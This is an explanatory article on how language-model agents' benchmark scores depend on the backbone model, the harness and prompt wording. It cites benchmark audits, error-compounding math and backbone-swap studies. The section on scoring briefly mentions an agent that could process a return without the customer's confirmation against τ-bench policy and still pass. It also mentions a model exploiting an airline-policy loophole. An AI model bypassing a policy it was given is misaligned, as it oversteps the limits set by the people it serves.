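# How the performance of language-model agents depends on the underlying model and on the wording of prompts

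## What an agent system consists of and what its score measures

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or look anything up. An agent system, or agent, combines a language model with software that lets the model do these things and work on a task over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, are coding agents. A programmer types a request, and the agent searches the project, edits files and runs tests until it finishes the job or something stops it. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check of the result, and usually report the share of tasks that each agent solves.

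The language model inside an agent is called its backbone, and it produces every decision and action. Everything around the backbone is the harness, which many sources call a "scaffold" or "framework". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the harness into six parts: an interface that makes raw output from the environment usable by the model, a manager for the context (the text the model receives), a control loop, an interface that turns the model's text into executable operations, a store for files and history, and a layer of checks and permissions. The backbone, the harness and the wording of the instructions all affect the agent's score. How much each contributes matters to anyone choosing a model, reproducing a result or deciding from a test whether a model is dangerous.

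### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short coding job from start to finish. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. Before the model produces anything, the harness assembles the context from the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task on every call to the model), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request, in that order.

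The model answers with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the call names the tool for shell commands and contains the command that runs the project's tests. The command doesn't run until the harness parses the call and executes it. The harness then adds the output, three failures, to the context and calls the model again. On the second turn, the model calls a tool to read auth.ts and its test file, and the harness adds their contents to the context. On the third, the model calls tools to make an edit and rerun the tests, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply is a single sentence reporting the fix, and this harness stops when a reply contains no tool call. The trajectory of an attempt is the full record of the model's outputs and the environment's responses, in order.

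The harness seems to do little in a smooth case like this one, but its rules matter when something goes wrong. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes a deliberately simple harness for coding tasks. If the model's reply is badly formatted or a command takes too long, mini-SWE-agent adds an error message to the conversation and continues. It stops when a command's output begins with a set completion marker, or when the attempt reaches a limit on steps or cost. Other harnesses have different rules, and one may reject an attempted tool call that another accepts. Anthropic points out that a cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the example above before the edit. With that cap, the same model, reasoning in the same way, would have failed a task that it can do.

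In a long task, where an instruction is written can affect whether the model still has it in later steps, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex sends the whole history again with each call, so the prompt grows with every step. Once the prompt passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic's harness similarly summarizes older messages, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Rules in a project's CLAUDE.md file are more likely to remain because the harness inserts that file again with every request.

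### The loop in notation

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the loop into symbols. Slightly simplified, one step is

aₜ ~ π(c(sₜ))

Here t counts the steps and sₜ is the state of the attempt, meaning everything that has accumulated so far, including any memory the harness keeps. The function c is the harness's choice of what the model sees. The backbone is π, which assigns a probability to each possible output, and the sign ~ means that the action aₜ is a random draw from those probabilities. The same context can thus lead to different actions on different occasions. The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the harness works out the next state:

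sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where U stands for the harness's updating code. In the example, a₁ is the command that runs the tests, o₁ is the report of three failures, and s₂ contains the original request plus both. The model never has direct access to sₜ. It receives c(sₜ), and it retains nothing from one call to the next except what the harness puts back in.

Outside choices enter this loop at three places. One is π, where the developer chooses the model and its settings, such as the amount of reasoning per reply. The software that runs the model can also matter. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that identical model weights can give different outputs on different inference engines.

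Another is the text in c. Anyone with access to the system prompt or a tool description can edit it without changing the model or the code.

The last is U, the code that interprets the model's output, carries out actions, records the results and decides whether to continue. The boundary between c and U is slightly unclear in practice. For example, a harness can shorten a long test log either when it stores the log or when it shows the log to the model, and the model receives the same text either way.

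A difference at any of these places affects later steps, because each observation becomes part of the state from which the model chooses its next action. If an unclear tool description leads the model to open the wrong file at step two, that file is in the context at step three. Zhang and colleagues use this feedback to argue for a much stronger claim, that the harness often matters more than the model among comparable frontier models.

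### ReAct and the habit of reasoning before acting

The usual form of the loop, in which the model writes some reasoning and then an action, comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. ReAct expands the set of permitted actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all natural-language text. An output from L, known as a thought, does not change the environment or return an observation. It only adds text to the context for the next step, such as a plan or a note on what went wrong.

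Yao and colleagues got this behavior from an existing model, PaLM-540B, by prompting alone. They placed one to six worked examples in the prompt, each a hand-written sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, against 58.9% for acting without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. The gains on FEVER were small and the model is long out of date, but the format is still in use. Many current models can return tool calls in a structured form, so the harness doesn't have to extract an action from free text.

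### What the model reads and who wrote it

The context looks like one long document to the model, but several people and programs have written parts of it.

| Layer | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing rules on conduct and procedure | The harness's developers, sometimes with additions from the model's provider or the user |
| Project instruction files | Conventions for one body of code, in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The people who work on that project |
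| Tool descriptions | What each tool does and what arguments it takes | The harness's developers, and outside developers whose tools the user connects |
| Worked examples | Sample tasks with the steps that solve them | The harness's developers or the researchers running a test |
| Task statement | The job to be done | The user or, in a test, the benchmark's authors |
| Earlier steps | Previous outputs and the environment's replies | The backbone and the environment, in a format the harness sets |

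Codex, for example, combines these layers into one input. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server controls the system message and the order of the first few items, while the Codex program on the user's machine supplies general instructions and the list of tools. These are followed by a description of the sandbox (the limits on what commands may access), any instructions from the user's settings and project files, such as AGENTS.md (InfoQ, 2026), a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

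According to Bolin, Codex comes with instructions written for particular models, so switching the model also switches the instructions. This makes models harder to compare, because a tester who changes the backbone and leaves every other setting at its default changes both π and c.

Benchmarks add their own text to the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping it separate from the text the harness adds. The benchmark's text includes things like a required answer format or the role of a customer-service worker. The harness's text includes demonstrations, planning routines and advice on recovering from errors, which may differ considerably between two testers running the same benchmark.

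### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on agents comes from four sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems drawn from real issue reports in open-source Python projects. Software engineers screened the problems for fairness. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests without breaking anything else (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

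Terminal-Bench evaluates agents on tasks at a computer's command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. Each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced, simulates customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), with a second language model playing the customer. The agent has to follow a written policy while using tools that read and change a database, and it succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and its messages contained the necessary information.

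GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 466 questions that have short, unambiguous answers and call for web browsing, tool use and the handling of images and other media. When it was published, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly.

None of these benchmarks is a fixed standard. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model it probed could also reproduce the original repair or exact problem details for some tasks, a sign that those tasks had been in the training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench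 Pro tasks are broken.

Terminal-Bench has changed even more. *Agentic Coding*, by the data company Snorkel AI, counts five versions between May 2025 and August 2026. Scores can differ greatly between versions. Claude Fable 5 in the Claude Code harness scored 83.1% on version 2.1, according to Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, and 33.8% on version 3.0, which has a new set of tasks.

Older results are still somewhat useful for comparing an agent before and after a change to its prompt, even when the scores themselves are unreliable, because a test that rejects correct solutions lowers both scores. Leaked solutions are a worse problem for comparisons between models, since one model may have memorized more of them than another.

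### What the score counts

The usual headline number is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. With N tasks, n attempts at each, and xᵢ successes on task i, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σᵢ (xᵢ / n)

Suppose an agent attempts each of a benchmark's three tasks five times, succeeding five times on the first, three times on the second and never on the third. Its pass@1 is (1 + 0.6 + 0) / 3, or about 53%. A single run, with one attempt at each task, gives a rougher estimate of the same quantity. The average also doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50%, as does an agent that solves every task half the time. The related measures pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed) distinguish these two agents.

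An agent succeeds at a task when its result passes the benchmark's check. In the coding example, the model's closing statement that all tests now pass would not count as success by itself, because a benchmark would run its own tests on the edited code. A check can also pass an agent that should fail or fail one that should pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in τ-bench could violate the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still receive full marks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

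### Whose score it is

An agent's score describes the combination of backbone, harness, prompts and tasks that produced it, rather than the backbone alone. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 lists harness and model in separate columns, and GPT-5.5 appears twice, with 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the harness that the benchmark's team provides.

Many published tables list only the model's name. The research group Epoch AI says on its Terminal-Bench page that each result is for a combination of model and agent, yet its leaderboard shows only the best combination for each model. This probably favors models that developers have tried in many harnesses, since they have had more chances to score high. SWE-bench has an open leaderboard and also a stricter view in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. The stricter view makes models easier to compare, but only on their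 performance in that harness.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness under the same conditions, the four-point difference is evidence about the models, at least within that harness. If each ran in an agent that its developers had tuned separately, the difference is between two complete products, and the model that scored 58 may be the better one.

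## How the model's reasoning limits what the agent can do

Two underlying models that score almost the same on short questions can have very different success rates on long tasks. An agent makes dozens of decisions in a row, and a single bad one may ruin the result, so a small difference in reliability at each step can become a large difference in the share of tasks solved.

### How step errors compound

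Suppose that a task takes n steps, that every step has to be right, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before. The probability of completing the task is then

success = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 200 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 69 steps |
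| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% | 138 steps |

The best and worst of these models would score 1.5 points apart on a test of single steps, a difference that could easily go undetected in a small test. On 50-step tasks, they are more than 40 points apart.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find H, the number of steps in the longest task that a model can complete with a given probability s. Setting pᴴ = s gives H = ln(s) / ln(p). When p is close to 1, ln(p) is roughly −(1 − p), so for a 50% success rate H is about 0.69 / (1 − p), and halving the error rate roughly doubles H. The effect is much weaker for unreliable models, where going from 80% to 81% accuracy per step only extends H from 3.1 steps to 3.3. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on short benchmarks while the length of task that models can handle grows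 exponentially.

### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant and that a single error makes the whole task fail. But agents can recover from many errors. For example, a coding agent that breaks a test can read the failure message and undo the change. If an agent with 98% accuracy per step repairs half of its errors, it performs like one with 99%, and its success rate over 50 steps is 61% instead of 36%.

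Errors can also make later steps worse, because they stay in the context. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did the task without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

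To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When none were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, which suggests that a long context alone lowers accuracy. As the researchers added more wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a record of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were less affected by length, but not by errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

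Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning first, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may reward getting the task right over continuing the pattern, or that it may help to have the reasoning from earlier turns removed from the context. Removing old turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, so a change to the harness can partly make up for this weakness in the underlying model.

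The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, handled no more than six. Among models that reason before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models are from 2025 and the absolute numbers are out of date, but the spread is still informative because all of the models can add two numbers.

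Adding up numbers is much simpler than repairing software. A real task may allow several correct plans with different numbers of steps. The scoring also gave no credit for correcting a mistake later. Sinha and colleagues do report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA, but they describe success on their own task as necessary rather than sufficient for long real-world work.

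### When one judgement decides the outcome

Some failures have little to do with the number of steps. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents, which combine 8 harnesses with 14 models, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent failed the same 55 tasks, 12 of which require changing at most ten lines in one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção trace the failure in 10 of the 12 to misjudging where or how widely to change the code, typically by repairing the symptom instead of the cause.

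One of these bugs is in matplotlib, a plotting library. On some high-resolution screens, a figure's resolution setting doubles each time a user saves and reloads the figure. The correct repair is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent worked for 61 steps, understood the doubling, and tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code. Executing that plan more carefully would not have helped. Some of the 12 tasks may be unfair rather than hard, since OpenAI audited a set of often-failed problems and found faulty tests or descriptions in most of them.

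The same data also contradict the simple formula's implication that extra steps only add chances to fail. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, those that succeeded took more steps, an average of 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed. Each agent's failed attempts were 14% to 112% longer on average than its successful ones, but this is largely because hard tasks take longer. Agents that read more code before their first edit had higher success rates (a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50). These correlations don't prove that reading and testing cause success, because stronger models may do more of both and also write better code. One agent, Trae with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending almost no steps on tests.

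### Swapping the model inside one harness

Mehtiyev and Assunção mainly ask whether the underlying model or the harness matters more. Six of their agents use the same harness, SWE-agent, with different models. Their success rates range from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of 51.5 percentage points. With six models in another harness, OpenHands, success rates differ by up to 31.5 points.

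For example, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 each used SWE-agent to work on the same bug in the web framework Django. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked the result several times. GPT-4 took 36 actions. It also found the correct file, but its repeated edits produced 28 syntax errors, and it never ran the project's tests.

Changing the harness but not the model made less difference, and the difference shrank with newer models. In the table, agreement is the share of tasks on which agents with the same model had the same outcome, whether success or failure.

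| Backbone | Harnesses and success rates | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands 53.0%, SWE-agent 33.6% | 19.4 points | 71% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenHands 70.4%, SWE-agent 66.6% | 3.8 points | 85–88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sonar 79.2%, OpenHands 78.3% | 0.9 points | 93% |

Agents that shared a harness but not a model agreed less often, on 47% to 85% of tasks in SWE-agent and 66% to 88% in OpenHands. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that success depends mainly on the model and that the harness matters less with each generation.

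The first conclusion is well supported for these agents. But the 51.5-point difference covers more than a year of progress in models, while SWE-agent and OpenHands were both established designs. A comparison with a crude harness would have made harnesses look more important. The agreement figures depend partly on the success rates. Two agents whose success rates differ by 51.5 points can agree on at most 48.5% of tasks, so the 47% at the bottom of SWE-agent's range mostly reflects the gap in scores. High success rates also raise agreement. The two agents with Claude Opus 4.5 would agree on about 67% of tasks even if their successes were unrelated, and the two with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 49%. The observed figures of 93% and 71% are much higher, although some of the excess must come from tasks that are easy or hard for every agent.

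The evidence that harnesses are becoming less important is weaker. The gaps of 19.4 and 3.8 points are between SWE-agent and OpenHands, but the gap of 0.9 is between Sonar and OpenHands, so the series doesn't follow one pair of harnesses over three generations. The gap also depends heavily on which harnesses are compared. A third harness, EPAM-AI, reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and including it widens the spread for that model from 3.8 to 10.2 points. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to differ, since 11% of the tasks were not solved by any agent. GPT-5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differed by five points between two harnesses, which suggests that harness effects had not disappeared by 2026.

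#### A short and a long system prompt

SWE-agent's system prompt has about 350 characters, with instructions to explore the code, reproduce the error, edit, verify and consider edge cases. OpenHands's prompt has 5,602 characters in eight sections, with advice on efficient commands, code quality, workflow and debugging. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the two agents did similar amounts of testing (18.2 and 20.0 actions per attempt) and took a similar number of steps (medians of 56 and 60). They used somewhat different tools, and their success rates differed by 3.8 points (see the table). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands did 19.4 points better. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that strong models need less guidance and that short prompts may suit them better.

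That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt, because SWE-agent and OpenHands also differ in their editing tools and the rest of their code, any of which could have helped the older model. Measuring the prompt's effect would require testing both prompts in the same harness.

#### The limits of leaderboard data

Mehtiyev and Assunção took their trajectories from submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard instead of running the agents themselves. This gave them far more agents than most researchers can afford to run, but the submitting teams chose which models to combine with which harnesses, and they chose at different times. A team may also have tuned its harness for the model it submitted. Only a few models appear in more than one harness.

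The data also include only one run per agent, so they can't be used to estimate how much scores vary between runs. The 0.9-point gap between Sonar and OpenHands is only four or five tasks out of 500, and a second run could plausibly reverse it. A gap of 51.5 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Designs that presuppose a capable model

Some agent designs need a more capable model than others. Self-correction, the best-known example, helps only if the model can work out what went wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short comment on each failed attempt and added the comment to the context of the next one. With GPT-4, the method raised success on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 80% to 91%, but with StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, it brought no improvement.

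Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that many reported gains from self-correction depended on outside information, such as using the known correct answer to decide when the agent should stop. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school mathematics problems without such help, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, because it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

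Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. In the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested, earlier mistakes did not make further mistakes more likely. Prompting non-thinking models to verify their answers was no substitute for this training, because it did not completely eliminate self-conditioning.

Self-correction is easier when the environment reports errors, but the model still has to find a better approach. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) describes an agent that turns puzzles and scheduling problems into programs for a constraint solver. In one puzzle, letters stand for digits in a sum of 20-digit numbers. The model first treated each number as a single variable, which caused an error because the numbers were too large for the solver. It then rewrote the sum column by column with carried digits, as a person would on paper, and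 this worked. After Szeider corrected and clarified a benchmark of 101 problems, the agent solved all of them in each of three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Szeider also tried six models on ten of the problems, and their results differed most on a basketball schedule with nine kinds of constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 solved it in all three attempts, while Grok-code-fast-1 and DeepSeek v3.2 never did. Some attempts reached a 20-minute limit with no sign in their logs of progress toward a solution, so more rounds of feedback would probably not have helped.

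Dividing the work among several agents has a similar weakness, because one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 180 configurations, using models from three families. Agents that worked independently multiplied errors 17.2-fold, while a central coordinator limited this to 4.4-fold. Even with a capable model, adding agents doesn't always help. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding more tended to help little or even reduce success, though this figure comes from a statistical fit to these benchmarks and may not hold generally. The effect also depended on the task. Central coordination improved results by 81% on financial analysis, which is easy to split up, but every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent on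 a planning task whose steps depend on each other.

### Trying another model in application papers

Many papers that present an agent for a particular job briefly test it with other underlying models, usually to show that the design doesn't depend on one model. Three papers from 2026 report very different results from this test, and the results depend a lot on what each design requires the model to do.

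#### Root-cause localization

*Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents RCLAgent, which looks for the faulty component when a large online service slows down. It follows a slow request through the service and assigns a separate agent to each operation. Each agent examines logs and measurements, reads the reports of the agents below it, and passes a short hypothesis upward.

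The researchers tested six models on six parts of one dataset. They scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, which gives an attempt 100 if the true cause is first in the agent's list, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. The table gives simple averages over the six parts.

| Backbone | HumanEval score | Average reciprocal rank in RCLAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.7 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen (32B) | 89.0 | 55.6 |
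| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 92.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 86.6 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 | 8.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 are less than seven points apart on HumanEval, but in RCLAgent Claude scores almost eight times as high as GPT-4. This is roughly what one would expect if errors compound as reports move up the chain, but there may be other causes. GPT-4 did worse than Llama 3.1 70B despite a better HumanEval score, which could mean that it had trouble with the tools or the required format rather than with diagnosis. The prompts may also have suited Claude best, since it was the system's default model. The ranking also varied across the six parts, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen beat Claude on two of them.

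#### Clinical scoring

The choice of model made little difference to AgentScore, a system that builds short checklists to predict outcomes such as death in hospital (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, 2026). A language model proposes rules, such as giving a patient one point if a certain blood value is above 30. Ordinary code then tests each rule on patient data and discards those that predict poorly or largely duplicate an earlier rule. Language-model agents also check that the rules make medical sense and suggest combinations, but code evaluates every proposed checklist and keeps the best.

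GPT-5 gave the best results overall, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 only slightly behind. The small gap is unsurprising because, unlike in a chain of steps where every decision has to be right, the model has up to 100 rounds to find a handful of good rules, and a bad proposal only wastes time. If each proposal is acceptable with probability q, the chance of at least one acceptable rule in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With 50 tries this is 99.5% for a model with q = 0.1 and almost 100% for one with q = 0.2, so a model that is twice as good gains only about half a percentage point.

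The checks have to be reliable for this to work. When the researchers replaced the whole procedure with a single unconstrained model, the average AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. (AUROC is the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)

#### Bug localization

The agent in *BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) falls between these cases. It reads a bug report and ranks the files most likely to need a change. A search program first picks a small set of candidates. The model then scores these files from outlines of their contents, and finally reads selected code and ranks the best files again.

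| Backbone | Correct file ranked first, outlines only | With the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.6% | 79.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 86.7% |

The two open-weight models perform almost equally well, although one is nearly four times the size of the other, and Claude performs clearly better than both. The final stage helps the weaker models more and cuts Claude's lead roughly in half. No model can make up for the search program missing the correct file, which was absent from the candidates in all 14 cases where the agent failed with Claude.

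Al Mamun and Uddin also ran a competing agent, LocAgent, with the newer Claude model, and it got worse at finding the right function. Its first choice was correct in 38.6% of cases, compared with a published 55.4% with Claude 3.5. When looking for files, the newer model often returned only one or two candidates, so LocAgent's first choice was right more often, but its top three included the right file less often. Part of the change may be due to the sample, because the file test with the new model covered only 182 of the 300 cases. Still, a better model can lower an agent's score if the rest of the agent depends on how the old model behaved.

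#### What two or three backbones can show

Testing an agent with a second model can disprove a claim that its design works with any model, as RCLAgent's results with GPT-4 do. If the agent performs well with both models, the design isn't tied to one of them. Two or three models are not enough to establish how performance changes with capability, because they usually differ in size, training data, training method and fit with the prompt all at once. Al Mamun and Uddin infer from their two open-weight models that size matters little in their design, but the models come from different developers, and better training could have made up for the smaller model's size. Sinha and colleagues had up to four sizes from a single family and still declined to fit a scaling law.

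Results from small samples are easy to overinterpret. In Szeider's test, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 97% of runs and the supposedly weaker Sonnet 4.5 in 100%. Szeider suggests that this may be because the prompt was optimized for Sonnet, but the difference is one failed run out of 30, which could also be chance.

Running a simpler or competing agent on each backbone as well is more informative. If only the new agent is tested on each model, a higher score with one model may just mean that this model is better at the job in any harness. Al Mamun and Uddin ran both their agent and LocAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 182 cases that LocAgent completed, their agent ranked the correct file first in 90.6%, against 82.4% for LocAgent, so its advantage on those cases doesn't come from having a better model.

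## How the wording of the task changes what the agent does

Language models can give different answers to prompts that a person would read as the same. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of test prompts, such as the spacing, capitalization and punctuation between fields. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This was an extreme case, and the model is long out of date.

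Those tests required one short answer. In an agent, the wording of the task can affect every decision, and a changed action alters the context for every later step. If a paraphrase has a 1% chance of changing any one decision, it has about a 40% chance of changing at least one of 50 decisions.

An agent may take different steps when the task is reworded and still succeed, so the effect of wording on the score has to be measured. The size of that effect depends on which part of the text changes.

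### Worked examples in ReAct prompts

Early ReAct agents, which alternate between written thoughts and actions, learned what to do largely from worked examples in the prompt. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) used AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, to test which features of those examples mattered. The agent gets a task, such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet, and has to search cabinets and counters for the object because the game describes a place only after the agent goes there. The six kinds of task are putting one object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, and cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object.

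The original ReAct prompt contains two worked examples of the same kind of task the agent has to solve. Verma and colleagues changed the examples but not the task or the game. The table shows success rates for some of their changes, measured on 134 tasks for the two GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the other models.

| Change to the worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
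|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Steps within thoughts reversed | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| One example from another kind of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
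| Both examples from another kind of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

When both examples came from another kind of task, every model failed almost all the tasks. Claude 3 Opus went from 34 successes in 60 tasks to 4, and GPT-4 from 14 to none. Drops this large can't be chance, but Claude's drop from 56.6% to 50% in three other rows might be, since it amounts to only four tasks. A single unsuitable example did less damage and had little effect on Claude. Verma and colleagues also tried a prompt with six examples, one for each kind of task. It made little difference to the three models whose context window was large enough for it, so a relevant example seems to help even when most of the others are irrelevant.

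The six kinds of task share most of their actions, so Verma and colleagues argue that an agent able to reason about the game should have managed with any of the examples. They conclude that the models were imitating the examples rather than reasoning. A simpler explanation for part of the collapse is that the agents may not have known the commands they needed. The original prompt introduces the game in one line, so an agent has to learn most of the commands from the examples. For tasks that involve putting an object somewhere, the researchers substituted examples of examining an object, which may never show the command for putting something down.

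Missing commands are probably only part of the explanation, though. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two objects, which requires no new command. Its success rate was 9%, compared with 52% when the examples matched the task. After seeing examples of heating an object, it also failed every time at putting an object somewhere, although heating includes that step.

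#### Synonyms

The synonym test shows that the same change in wording can affect closely related models differently. Verma and colleagues replaced 36 names in the examples, so that a cabinet became a cupboard and a microwave became an oven, while the game kept the old names. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 37 successes to 2, but the closely related GPT-3.5-Instruct did slightly better than before. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have failed because it copied names from the examples into its commands. The game matches names exactly, so it would reject a command to go to cupboard 1 if it only had a cabinet 1.

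#### Text that the models barely used

Other changes that should have mattered had little effect. When Verma and colleagues replaced the helpful thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task, the three GPT models did about as well as before or better. The same was true when the steps within each thought were in the wrong order. The agents' own thoughts did not guide them reliably either. The command that followed a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

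Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that ReAct's success does not depend on the content of the thoughts. The results for the GPT models fit that view, but Claude 3 Opus, the most successful model tested, dropped from 34 successes to 18 with the stock phrase, so it apparently did use the content. With only one model that strong, it is hard to say whether better models in general rely more on the content of the thoughts.

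All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Many current agents learn about available commands from tool descriptions instead of examples, so they are probably less vulnerable to this kind of collapse. But they still have to interpret the user's request, and users phrase the same request in many ways.

### Paraphrasing the request

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of rewording in agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using 165 questions from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

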